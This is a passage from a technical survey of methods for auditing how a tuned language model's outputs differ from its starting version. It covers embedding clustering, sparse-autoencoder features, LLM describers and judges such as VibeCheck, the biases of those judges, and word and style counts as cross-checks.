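Suppose that an embedding has only two dimensions, that half the prompts are about bread and half about tax, and that the four kinds of response lie at these points:

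| | Bread | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | (−3, −0.5) | (3, −0.5) |
| Tuned policy | (−3, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) |

The first number depends only on the subject and the second only on the policy. If k-means with two clusters splits the responses by subject, the centres are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and every response has a squared distance of $0.5^2 = 0.25$ from its centre. If it splits them by policy, the centres are at (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), and the squared distance is $3^2 = 9$. The split by subject is therefore 36 times better on the measure that k-means minimises. In that split, half of each cluster comes from the starting policy and half from the tuned one, so an auditor who compares the shares finds no difference, even though the two policies never give the same answer.

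PCA makes this worse because the first dimension holds 9 of the 9.25 units of variance. An analyst who keeps only the top component retains 97% of the variance but loses the whole shift.

With four clusters, k-means would separate all four points. But real prompts cover hundreds of subjects, and k-means uses each extra cluster where it most reduces the total squared distance. The two policies' points are one unit apart, so splitting bread into sourdough and flatbread reduces the total more than splitting it by policy if the two kinds of bread are equally common and more than one unit apart.

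In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) averaged the embeddings of posts from each of 28 Reddit communities and measured the distances between the averages. For two sizes of a pretrained embedding model, these distances correlated with differences in topic at 0.62 and 0.60, but with differences in style at only 0.31 and 0.30. Their style measure was crude (sentence length, variety of vocabulary and function words), and they compared community averages rather than clusters of single texts, but the distances did track topic more closely than style, as the example assumes.

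Their main question was whether embeddings reproduce categories that experts recognize. For the 17 communities concerned with mental health, they recorded which symptoms belonged to each and compared the overlap in symptoms with the distances between embeddings. The correlations were 0.541 for the smaller model and 0.628 for the larger. Training the models to tell the 28 communities apart raised the correlations to 0.712 and 0.763. Embeddings without this extra training therefore do reflect experts' categories, but only roughly, even for subject matter.

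With all 28 communities, the untrained scores looked better, at 0.703 and 0.735. But the 11 other communities, such as those about jokes and personal finance, had no symptoms on the list, so a model could score well just by separating them from the rest. When Zhu and colleagues controlled for topic, the smaller model's 0.703 fell to 0.42. Similarly, when an auditor's clusters match an expected grouping of the responses, a broad difference in subject may account for most of the match.

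Clusters sometimes follow the source of a text rather than its subject. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) clustered summaries of bills from the United States Congress together with senators' tweets, and many clusters came almost entirely from one source. Bill summaries and tweets differ far more than two chatbots' answers usually do. The outputs of a raw pretrained model and its chat version might differ that much, though, and two clusters could then separate them almost perfectly. The auditor would know that the outputs had shifted but would still have to find out how.

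### Removing the subject

Pairing the two policies' responses to each prompt can remove the effect of subject. In the example, subtracting the starting policy's embedding from the tuned policy's gives (0, 1) for every prompt, because the subject cancels. But this vector has no label, and it could stand for longer answers, warmer ones or ones with more lists. To interpret it, an auditor can read the pairs that differ most in that direction, or check whether a response's position along it rises with any of the style counts. The auditor can also have a describer write notes on each pair, then cluster the notes.

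If tuning changed all the answers in the same way, the average of these difference vectors is enough to describe the change. Clustering them makes sense if tuning did different things to different prompts, for instance adding lists to practical answers and warnings to medical ones. But single difference vectors are noisy. Suppose each response varies at random around its policy's typical answer to the prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 384 dimensions. The noise from the two responses then adds $2 \times 384 \times 0.01 = 7.7$ to the average squared length of a difference vector, while a shift of length 1 adds only 1. Averaging over 1,000 prompts cuts the noise to 0.008, so the average vector is reliable even where clusters of single vectors would reflect mostly chance. Sampling ten responses per prompt from each policy and averaging them would cut the noise in each prompt's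 vector to 0.77.

A second approach removes the subject from the embeddings. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that changes embeddings as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering a chosen label. Fan and colleagues used it to erase the source of each text. On bill summaries and newspaper articles, this made clusters from all ten embedding models match the texts' policy areas better. For MiniLM, agreement, measured by the adjusted Rand index, rose from 0.148 to 0.268.

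An auditor who copied this directly and erased the policy label would delete the shift. The label to erase is the prompt's subject, defined broadly. If each of 1,000 prompts had its own label, the labels would outnumber the embedding's 384 dimensions, and erasing them would leave nothing. With 20 subjects, the formula removes at most 19 directions, though differences within each subject remain. Fan and colleagues also warn that the projection can distort the remaining information.

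The third remedy is to retrain the embedding model so that distance reflects the difference the analyst cares about. In *PRISM*, Douglas, Balci and Aylett–Bullock (2026) had GPT-5 judge whether the two texts in each of 1,000 pairs were "saying essentially the same thing", then trained a small model on the answers. The judging cost about 20 cents. On new pairs, they measured the probability that a pair judged the same would get a higher similarity score than a pair judged different. For film reviews, training raised this from 0.584, little better than chance, to 0.912.

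Part of that gain comes from the set-up, because they chose pairs that were hard for the original model and also used GPT-5's judgments for the test. A summary score for cluster purity, measured against the reviews' own positive and negative ratings, rose less, from 0.900 to 0.948. For short political statements, it barely changed, from 0.635 to 0.641. An auditor could instead ask whether two responses have the same style, and include pairs about different subjects so that the model learns to ignore subject. The result would depend on which responses GPT-5 labels as having the same style.

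### Embeddings whose dimensions have labels

Sparse-autoencoder features allow an analyst to discard the subject by name. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which need not be the model that wrote it. At every token the reader has an internal state $\mathbf{x}$, a list of numbers. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list $\mathbf{a}$ and then tries to rebuild the original:

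$$\mathbf{a}=\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and vectors $\mathbf{b}$ are learned in training. Training favors a close reconstruction and few non-zero entries in $\mathbf{a}$. As a result, each of the 65,536 entries in $\mathbf{a}$ tends to be active for one recognizable thing, such as a mention of dogs. A language model labels each feature by describing the difference between ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not. A text's value on a feature is the feature's highest value at any token in the text.

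Because the features have labels, an analyst can keep only the relevant ones before clustering. For 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, Jiang and colleagues kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning" and recorded only whether each feature was present in each solution. They measured the similarity of two solutions as the number of features present in both divided by the number present in either.

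Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary (dense) embeddings grouped the solutions by problem topic (time and distance, money, or counting objects). An embedding model that accepts instructions did the same, even when told to represent the texts by reasoning style. The filtered features produced one group of solutions that ordered their steps with "First" and "Then", another that used connectives such as "so" and "since", and a third written more directly. These groups were only slightly tighter than random samples in the dense embedding space, so clustering the dense embeddings was unlikely to find them.

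This is the clearest evidence that clustering can find differences of style, but the groups depend heavily on a few common words. Counting "First", "Then", "so" and "since" would probably separate many of the same solutions without a 70-billion-parameter model. The analyst also had to specify the kind of difference in advance.

Jiang and colleagues had some success without filtering the features. Descriptions of films fell into groups such as those that opened with "A" or "An" and those that began "The story of", while dense embeddings grouped them by genre. They also tested filtered features on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. The features recovered each of these four properties more precisely than the other embeddings did. On real tweets, however, neither the features nor the dense embeddings recovered the labelled sentiments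 and emotions. Jiang and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that an autoencoder may have learned many features for sadness and few for surprise, so the clusters divide sadness into kinds instead of separating it from surprise.

### Runs that disagree

Clustering the same texts again can give different clusters. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that the adjusted Rand index between runs of standard implementations is often only about 0.72. Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, ran BERTopic 1,140 times on two collections. In the larger one, the number of unassigned sentences ranged from 41,846 to 62,180, and the size of the twentieth-largest topic ranged from 117 to 1,421 sentences. Compton changed the settings between runs, so chance explains only part of this variation. K-means can also vary between runs because the usual version starts from random centres, although Compton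 treats it as fully repeatable once the number of clusters is fixed. The standard precaution is to run it many times and keep the result with the lowest total distance between texts and their cluster centres.

The auditor also has to choose the number of clusters. Fujita and colleagues compared their clusters with human categories using adjusted mutual information, which, like the adjusted Rand index, is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. For articles from 20 newsgroups, the score was 0.445 with five clusters, 0.588 with 20 and 0.569 with 40. But for tweets that people had sorted into six topics, the score was 0.504 with three clusters and 0.382 with six. An auditor has no human categories to check against, so it is sensible to report only differences that persist over a range of settings. *Embedding-Based Educational Taxonomies* (2026), for example, repeats its analysis for 48 combinations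 of the numbers of PCA dimensions and clusters, with each of two embedding models.

Agreement between runs does not prove that the clusters are right. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) shows this for LDA, using simulated texts whose true topics were known. The most repeatable number of topics was not necessarily the true number. In the bread and tax example, k-means would find the same two clusters in almost any run, but those clusters would never reveal the shift.

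### Gaps and islands on UMAP plots

Analysts often use UMAP to map the responses, with one colour for each policy. According to *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses such a map to display data analyses, close neighbours are similar, but a large distance shows only that two items are unrelated, not how different they are. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters anyway.

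In a ten-cluster example from *ClusterGraph* (2024), the UMAP plot showed one cluster alone at the top left and another close to the centre. In the original data, the cluster at the top left was nearer to the central cluster than the other one was. The layout also depends on where the program starts. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) found that default UMAP layouts from different random starts did not resemble each other.

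Even the islands in a UMAP plot can be artefacts, which matters for BERTopic because it clusters the UMAP output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clustered a neural network's representations of radio signals with and without UMAP. Using UMAP produced 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning, while omitting it produced 139 that were easier to interpret but covered somewhat fewer of the signals. Text may behave differently, but the comparison is easy to repeat with text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used another good check, varying the number of neighbours that UMAP considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissing any pattern that did not appear in every plot.

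### Language, length and unassigned responses

Clusters can also form around a property the auditor did not mean to study. Fan and colleagues embedded summaries of the same Swiss court cases in German and French, and the first principal component separated the two languages almost exactly. In one cross-language search test, a text's nearest neighbour was its match 18% of the time, and 83% of the time after they erased language information from the embeddings. If the prompts in an audit come in several languages, some clusters will probably correspond to languages, so it is better to analyse each language separately.

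Length is a more likely problem in an audit, since tuned responses are often longer. Its effect on distances depends on the embedding model, so the auditor should compare the average length of the responses in each cluster. *Taxonomy-aware distances between scholarly topic profiles via an exact simplex embedding* (2026) controlled for length when testing whether embeddings matched a classification of research topics. It divided the texts into ten length bands and shuffled the embeddings only within each band. An auditor can likewise compare the policies within each band. Many embedding models also use only the first few hundred tokens, in which case an offer of help at the end of a long answer has no effect on the answer's position.

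HDBSCAN can leave much of the data unclustered. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, it initially assigned no cluster to 39.7% of the comments and 49.9% of the posts. The researchers then moved all of these to the nearest cluster, which mixes poor matches with good ones. Researchers disagree on whether to use k-means to avoid this problem. *Experiments on Generalizability of BERTopic on Multi-Domain Short Text* (2022) recommends it because HDBSCAN left out most of the student course evaluations in the study. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* rejects k-means because it forces texts into clusters they do not fit.

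A comparison of policies should count unassigned responses separately. Suppose HDBSCAN leaves 500 of the starting policy's 1,000 responses unassigned but only 350 of the tuned policy's 1,000, because tuning has made its answers more uniform. A cluster that holds 4% of the assigned responses from each policy then contains 20 responses from the starting policy and 26 from the tuned one. It seems to have grown by 30%, as does every other cluster whose share of assigned responses stayed the same, because fewer of the tuned policy's answers are unusual.

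### Labels that fit only part of a cluster

A language model asked to label a cluster will usually produce something fluent whether or not the texts have much in common. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, all 3,142 clusters of comments received a label. Jiang and colleagues tell the model to answer "UNCLEAR" when it finds no common thread. They also test the labels by having a language model, given only the labels, assign each text to a cluster. A label's accuracy is the share of its cluster's texts that the model assigns to that cluster.

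They sorted chatbot responses into 50 clusters and listed labels ranging from the least to the most accurate. The five labels below sound equally plausible but differ widely in how many of their clusters' texts they recovered. Among the clusters from dense embeddings, "Assistant Expressing Confusion and Requesting Clarification" recovered 98.7% of its texts, "Standard Assistant Greeting" 33.3% and "Defining 'Machine Learning'" 3.4%. Among those from sparse-autoencoder features, "Identifying Capital Cities" recovered all its texts and "Presenting Code Snippets on Request" 0.5%.

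A label can score low without being false. If two clusters both contain code, both labels may fit the same texts, and nearly all of those texts may be matched to just one label. In either case, the auditor's conclusion may be wrong. If a cluster called "Standard Assistant Greeting" doubles in size after tuning, but the label fits only a third of it, the growth may have come entirely from responses the label doesn't fit. The auditor can check by having a judge apply the label to every response from both policies, including those outside the cluster, and comparing the two rates.

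## How language models are used to describe the difference

A language model can describe how two sets of outputs differ without being given a list of features. It can name a dismissive tone or a habit of hedging, which word counts and clusters show only indirectly. But its description, like a cluster label, can sound right and be wrong. Most current systems therefore propose hypotheses in one step and test them on more text in another.

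### Propose and verify

In 2022 GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at once, far too few to compare two large sets of texts. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) therefore split the task between two models in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They gave GPT-3 five texts from each set and had it complete a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". A second model, the verifier, then checked each completion on many more texts.

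Five random texts may not show the difference, so they first trained a classifier to predict which set a text came from. They then drew texts from the 5% it classified most confidently, the top 20%, and the full sets. They made ten draws at each level and generated two completions per draw, for a total of 60 hypotheses. They cut each completion at the first comma or full stop because GPT-3 tended to write double claims, such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", in which one half could be false.

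The verifier received one text from each set and answered whether the first fitted the hypothesis better than the second. Let $V(s,x_1,x_0)$ be 1 if it answered yes for hypothesis $s$ and 0 if it answered no. The score for the pair is

$$\hat h_s(x_1,x_0)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(V(s,x_1,x_0)-V(s,x_0,x_1)+1\bigr)$$

The formula uses both orders of each pair, so a verifier that always answers yes scores one half, the same as guessing. The average over 400 random pairs estimates how well the hypothesis distinguishes the two sets. The system returned the five best hypotheses.

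The test used 54 pairs of sets whose differences people had already described. GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, without extra training or a verifier, matched or nearly matched the human description for 7% of them. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%, also training GPT-3 on example hypotheses raised it to 61%, and switching to a version with 175 billion parameters raised it to 76%. Current models are far more capable, so these percentages are out of date, but the rise from 7% to 31% required only the verifier, not a more capable GPT-3.

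Some of the answers were better than the human descriptions. For example, researchers had used one data set to test whether models could tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described one side as quotes from film reviews and the other as film plot summaries, which is how the data set's creators had collected the sentences.

### Telling the describer what to look for

Two sets of texts usually differ in many ways, and only some of them matter to the analyst. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore gave the describer a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They also split each set in half, using one half to find hypotheses and the other to evaluate them. They measured a hypothesis $h$ by its *validity*,

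$$V(h)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in A}T(h,x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in B}T(h,x)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets and $T(h,x)$ is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that $h$ is true of text $x$. Asking people is expensive, so the system itself used a language model's estimate of $T$ to discard weak hypotheses.

To test the system, they wrote 300 artificial problems in which the sets differed in two ways. For example, one set might be English texts mostly about sport and the other French texts mostly about art, with a goal that concerned only topic. With GPT-4 as the describer, the system named the right difference 27% of the time. This fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the checking step, and 5% without either. On real problems, raters found 79% of an older model's hypotheses directly relevant when it was given the goal and 52% when it was not. An auditor of reward tuning could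 likewise ask for changes in style and leave out changes in accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues then paid people to check 21 discoveries from real data, and 13 held up. For these 13, the model's validity scores ranked the discoveries much as people's did (correlation 0.71), but they were too high. For example, the model gave a validity of 0.38, and people 0.16, to the discovery that reviews of a budget airline mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of its parent company. For four of the five discoveries the paper discusses in detail, the model's score was more than double the human one. Part of the gap may arise because the model scored the half of the texts that had been used to generate the hypotheses, while people scored the other half.

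### VibeCheck

The systems described so far compare unpaired texts of any kind. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the design to pairs of responses from two language models. GPT-4o read 20 pairs, five at a time, and proposed axes such as "formal to friendly". Two cheaper models then judged which response in each pair was higher on each axis. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

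VibeCheck kept an axis if the judges agreed clearly more often than chance and one model scored higher on it often enough. It then used a simple classifier to identify the models from the remaining axes. GPT-4o examined the pairs that the classifier got wrong for differences that the axes did not cover. This loop is VibeCheck's main addition, because it directs the describer to differences it has missed.

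In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, VibeCheck's axes identified the model correctly 69% of the time after one round and 80% after three. Ten generic axes that GPT-4o listed without reading any responses reached 72%, which is 22 of the 30 percentage points above chance that VibeCheck reached after three rounds. The generic axes also predicted which response users preferred about as well as VibeCheck's did.

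Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by ChatGPT and by human writers. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including the formality and length of ChatGPT's answers, but missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts.

### Turning notes on single prompts into hypotheses

The pipeline of Kempf and colleagues builds on VibeCheck but has the describer take notes on every prompt. It has five steps:

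1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads a prompt and both responses and lists the differences, naming either Model A or Model B as the one that shows each property more.
2. A program replaces both names with the same placeholder and keeps a record of the original names.
3. A program embeds the notes, reduces the dimensions with PCA and UMAP, and groups similar notes with HDBSCAN.
4. Gemini summarizes each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
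5. The program looks up the original names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the notes named. If fewer than 65% of them named the same model, it drops the cluster.

Hiding the model names lets "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" fall into the same cluster, where they count as opposing votes. If the names stayed in, the two kinds of note could form separate clusters, and each would look unanimous.

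This method still uses clustering, but on descriptions of the responses instead of the responses themselves. That avoids much of the trouble with subject matter, because a description such as "uses bullet points" is the same whether the prompt was about bread or tax. The other weaknesses of clustering remain. For instance, HDBSCAN may leave a rare difference unassigned, so it would never become a hypothesis.

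In the invented data, suppose the describer writes a note for each prompt on which only one policy used a bullet list. In this cluster, 490 of the 520 notes (94%) name the tuned policy, so it passes the 65% rule. Now suppose tuning made casual answers longer and technical answers shorter. The notes about length might split 55 to 45 between the two policies, and the program would drop them even though both changes are real. Running the pipeline separately on each kind of prompt would avoid this.

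Repetition is also hard to notice when the describer compares one pair of answers at a time. A single answer that opens with "Certainly!" is unremarkable, so the description may leave it out. The habit becomes obvious only across hundreds of answers, and a word list is better at catching it.

### Scoring a hypothesis

To score a hypothesis $h$, a judge compares the two responses to each of $n$ prompts. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the hypothesis applies on prompt $i$ and picks out the right model, −1 if it applies but picks out the wrong one, and 0 if the judge sees no difference or the hypothesis doesn't apply. Frequency $f$ and accuracy $a$ are then

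$$f=\frac{\#\{i: J_i\neq 0\}}{n},\qquad a=\frac{\#\{i: J_i=1\}}{\#\{i: J_i\neq 0\}}$$

Subtracting the share of prompts with a wrong verdict from the share with a right one combines them into a single number:

$$fa-f(1-a)=f(2a-1)$$

For bullet lists in the invented data, a judge that made no mistakes would give $f = 0.52$ and $a = 490/520 = 0.942$. The combined score would then be 0.46, the same as the paired difference from the style count, because the formula is the same calculation with a judge in place of a counting rule.

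Jiang and colleagues used a score of this kind to compare methods. Kempf and colleagues object that it can be the same for a rare but reliable trait and a common but faint one. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 - 1) = 0.1$. One that always applies and is right 55% of the time also scores $1 \times (2 \times 0.55 - 1) = 0.1$.

Over 1,000 prompts, the rare trait gives 100 right verdicts and no wrong ones, while the common trait gives 550 right and 450 wrong. By McNemar's test, the first result is 10 standard deviations from chance and the second is 3.2. The traits also call for different responses, since the rare one might be dangerous advice, which an auditor would want to examine case by case, while the common one might be a slight increase in formality that no single reader would notice.

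### New prompts and random order

The prompts that suggested a hypothesis are a poor test of it. A describer that reads the two long answers about radar could propose that the tuned policy discusses military technology, which would be true for those prompts. Kempf and colleagues run the judge on the original prompts only to remove hypotheses that fail there. They calculate frequency and accuracy on the 500 prompts they had set aside.

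In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use this testing to filter hypotheses about how two models differ. They sort prompts into groups, and GPT-5 writes a hypothesis for each group after reading about 20 responses from each model. A Qwen model then reads the hypothesis and one new response at a time, without being told which model wrote the response, and scores how well the response fits the hypothesis's description of each model. A hypothesis passes if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among passing hypotheses to 5%.

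One of their comparisons was between Llama 2 and a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, GPT-5 wrote 135 hypotheses, and none passed in any of three runs. Without the test, an auditor would have had 135 readable descriptions of changes and no good evidence for any of them. Some small changes may still have been real, because with 400 judgments per hypothesis, the strictest form of their threshold requires the scores to rank a response from the right model above one from the other about 60% of the time.

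The test does pass hypotheses when there is a real difference between the models. When Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, the pipeline found that persona in every run, even though the prompts were about other personas.

The order of the responses matters because many judges favour whichever comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first response 60% of the time when there is no difference. If the tuned policy's response always came first, a worthless hypothesis about it would be 60% accurate. Swapping the order at random lowers this to 50%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) notes that averaging repeated verdicts does not remove a preference for the first position, so more judgments in the same order would not help. Kempf and colleagues also don't tell the judge which model the hypothesis is about.

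### Ratings of interest and abstraction

A true hypothesis may still be useless, so Kempf and colleagues have three language models rate each one from 1 to 5 on two further scales. One is *interestingness*, which is how valuable the difference would be to a researcher or developer if it were confirmed. They instruct the models to assume that the hypothesis is true, to reward impact, novelty and specific predictions, and to mark down purely stylistic differences unless they clearly matter.

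*Abstraction level* measures how far a hypothesis is from the surface of the text. Hypotheses about single words or punctuation marks score 1, those about paragraph structure score 3, and those about general reasoning strategies or ways of dealing with the user score 5. "Uses more tables" scored 3.0, while the version about pipe and hyphen characters scored 1.33. A high score isn't necessarily better, since "produces better responses" is very abstract but gives an auditor almost no information.

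The interestingness scale is poorly suited to auditing reward tuning. The hypothesis about tables received the lowest possible score, 1.0, although it was accurate and the change was large. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with lists and bold text suggest that a dull change in formatting can be a direct result of a biased reward model. An auditor who reads only the most interesting hypotheses could miss such a change. Pope and colleagues create a similar risk by instructing the describer to focus more on content than on style or formatting.

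### Answers that change from run to run

A describer's findings can depend on the order it reads the texts in. Jiang and colleagues hid a few artificial patterns in 1,000 texts, such as Croatian texts full of emoji, and asked a language model to find unexpected correlations. They shuffled the texts ten times, and the model found the patterns in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature zero. This task involved one set of texts instead of two, but a describer that reads long batches of responses could well have the same problem. Dunlap and colleagues also report that repeated runs of VibeCheck can produce different axes.

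Word counts are steadier than a language model's explanations of them. In *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026), a language model searched a collection of texts and interpreted the word frequencies it found. The frequencies were the same in all three runs, but the model explained them with a three-part theory in two runs and a two-part theory in the third.

It is sensible to repeat the analysis and keep the findings that recur, but those findings can still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked language models to pick out genes that met a statistical threshold. The models' answers were nearly identical every time, but some had no genes in common with the correct list.

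### Vague, flattering and overloaded hypotheses

Describers tend to produce statements that a judge can't test properly. VibeCheck's instructions give "Content Quality" as an example of a bad axis because it doesn't define high quality. More specific words can also be ambiguous. Zhong and colleagues point out that people from different backgrounds disagree about which sentences are offensive, so "is more offensive" has no single correct score.

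A describer may also judge outputs too favorably. VibeCheck described ChatGPT's answers as cohesive, thorough and comprehensive but did not report that they could contain invented facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed a weakness it shares. This is a particular risk after reward tuning. If the reward model gives high scores to padded answers because they seem thorough, a describer may call them thorough for the same reason.

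Some hypotheses pass the test because they combine several claims. In one comparison by Pope and colleagues, one hypothesis was that the first model digressed, contradicted itself and made problematic statements, while the second reasoned step by step, was transparent and remarked on its limits as an AI. A judge could identify the models from the step-by-step reasoning alone, and the whole hypothesis would pass. Pope and colleagues warn that passing the test does not make every clause accurate. The auditor can split the hypothesis into single claims and test each one.

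### A judge that makes the same mistakes

Kempf and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash both to describe the difference and to judge whether the description holds on new prompts. If Gemini misclassifies confident answers as accurate, it may describe the tuned policy as more accurate and then confirm that description. Held-out prompts protect against chance patterns in the first sample, but they can't correct an error that Gemini makes on every sample.

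Judges also make errors. Kempf and colleagues asked Gemini whether two travel articles assumed that the reader was a woman. Both articles recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", yet Gemini's answer was yes for one and no for the other. One of VibeCheck's judges rated Llama's answer to a geometry question as more accurate than GPT-4's, although only GPT-4's was correct.

Using several judges helps correct errors that only one of them makes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a judge agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, but different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time, so the choice of judge can affect the result more than random variation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that panels of models from different companies can reduce bias, but also that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

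A panel of model judges doesn't help when all its members have the same bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of a response's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People apparently distinguish long answers from wordy ones more than the models do. In the invented data, where answers grew from 200 to 300 words, the panel might therefore agree that the tuned policy is wordier even if all the extra text is useful.

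### What it costs

Judging takes many calls to a language model. VibeCheck has two judges compare each pair of outputs on each axis in both orders, so scoring ten axes on 839 pairs takes 33,560 judgments. Kempf and colleagues reduce the number of calls by having the judge consider up to ten hypotheses at once. Jiang and colleagues found that proposing hypotheses with language models alone used two to eight times as many tokens as proposing them with sparse-autoencoder features.

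Using a language model to describe the difference now costs little. Pope and colleagues paid about nine cents per hypothesis, including the tests, or about $12 for 135 hypotheses, though they kept responses to 112 tokens. Longer responses would cost more, as would repeating the audit after every training run, whereas word and style counts cost almost nothing to repeat.

### Checking the describer by counting

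A counting rule doesn't interpret the text, so it is unlikely to repeat a describer's mistakes. Its own errors have different causes, so agreement between a count and a judge is stronger evidence than agreement between two language models.

For the claim about tables in Gemini's newer version, for example, the judge put the frequency at 11.4% and the accuracy at 96.5%, for a combined score of 10.6 percentage points. The direct count of tables rose by 13.2 points, so both methods show an increase of roughly the same size.

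Counting can also settle a question on which judges disagree. One of VibeCheck's axes was the use of personal pronouns, and its two judges agreed only weakly (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Dunlap and colleagues counted the words and found that "I", "we" and "you" appeared three times as often in Llama's responses. Zhong and colleagues' verifier also had trouble with a hypothesis about hyperlinks in spam, which a simple rule could check more reliably.

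Not every claim has such an obvious count:

| Describer's claim | Count that tests it | What a reader must still check |
|---|---|---|
| Uses more tables | Share of responses with a table | Whether the tables suit the questions |
| Addresses the user more directly | "You" per 1,000 words | Whether "you" means the user or people in general |
| Sounds more enthusiastic | Exclamation marks and words such as "great" per 1,000 words | Enthusiasm expressed in other ways |
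| Gives more warnings | Share of responses with "caution" or "consult" | Whether those words introduce a warning |
| Gives harmful advice | No reliable count | The whole claim |

Counts can be used to correct a describer's claim as well as to confirm it. In the invented data, the tuned policy uses more exclamation marks only because its answers are longer, and the rate per 1,000 words is unchanged. A describer could easily report just the increase, and a judge comparing whole responses would probably agree.

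Word lists are useful when a claim is about the subjects a model brings up. Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a Llama 3 model, including one about Albania's capital. According to their describer's output, the edited model kept turning to the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union. Computing log-odds ratios for "Albania" and "USSR" would test this claim in seconds, and a full word list might have revealed the pattern without a describer.

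The auditor should choose the count before seeing its result, and preferably apply it to new prompts, because with enough possible counts of "enthusiasm", one will probably support the claim by chance. For claims about things like harmful advice, the best check is to have people read random samples of the responses the judge flagged and the ones it didn't, without knowing which policy wrote each response.

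## What each method found when they were compared

Most published comparisons test describers against methods built on sparse-autoencoder features, and use counts only to confirm a finding afterwards. A brief search found no study that directly compares log-odds ratios and style counts with a describer on a tuned policy. Kempf and colleagues call theirs the first head-to-head comparison of methods that need only a model's outputs, but it includes neither kind of count. We can still partly test the counts by asking, for each published finding, whether a plain count would have detected it.

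### Length and formatting

Kempf and colleagues compared their describer pipeline with a feature method adapted from Jiang and colleagues. The feature method picks the sparse-autoencoder features that are active in more of one model's responses than the other's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turns them into hypotheses. The same judge tested both methods' hypotheses on new prompts.

For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, only the describer reported that the answers had become much shorter. The average fell from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. The describer's hypothesis about length had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%. The feature method probably missed the change because it records only whether a feature is active somewhere in a response, which reveals little about length. A length count shows the change immediately, and Kempf and colleagues used one to confirm it.

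An auditor would need the length count anyway to interpret the other results, because a describer's finding of fewer lists or examples might only reflect the drop in length.

The two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed less. The describer's hypotheses about them had an average accuracy of 63.4% and the feature method's 72.3%, but both methods averaged above 87% on the specially trained Qwen and Gemma models. Both methods reported that the newer version used more tables, and pattern matching confirmed this. The feature method also reported more mathematical notation, which the describer suggested only indirectly, through hypotheses that the older version lacked advanced formatting. Pattern matching found equations in 5.2% of the older version's responses and 11.1% of the newer one's. If these shares come from 1,000 prompts, the increase is nearly five standard errors even without pairing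 responses by prompt, so a routine count of equations would have detected it.

The describer's broadest claim about Gemini was that the newer version structured its answers with clear formatting and headings. The judge applied this claim to 87.4% of pairs, but it identified the right model in only 70.0% of those. "Clear formatting" covers several features, and most chatbot answers have some of it. Separate counts of headings, lists and bold text would show which changed.

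Jiang and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss-120b with nine other recent models shows the same problem with broad claims. They tested two describers that took notes on the responses to each prompt. One then summarized the notes, and the other clustered them. The clustering describer proposed that gpt-oss-120b used tables extensively, and the share of responses in which a judge found this was 34.6 percentage points higher for gpt-oss-120b than for any other model. The feature method's version of this hypothesis had a gap of 38.1 points. The summarizing describer combined tables, numbered sections and clear headings in one hypothesis, which shrank the gap to 7.7 points, a problem that counting tables alone would have avoided.

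Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that works token by token. It needs the probabilities that each model assigns to possible next tokens, so it requires more access than the texts alone. They fed one model's response to both models and scored each position $i$ by

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mathrm{KL}_i}{H_{1,i}+H_{2,i}}$$

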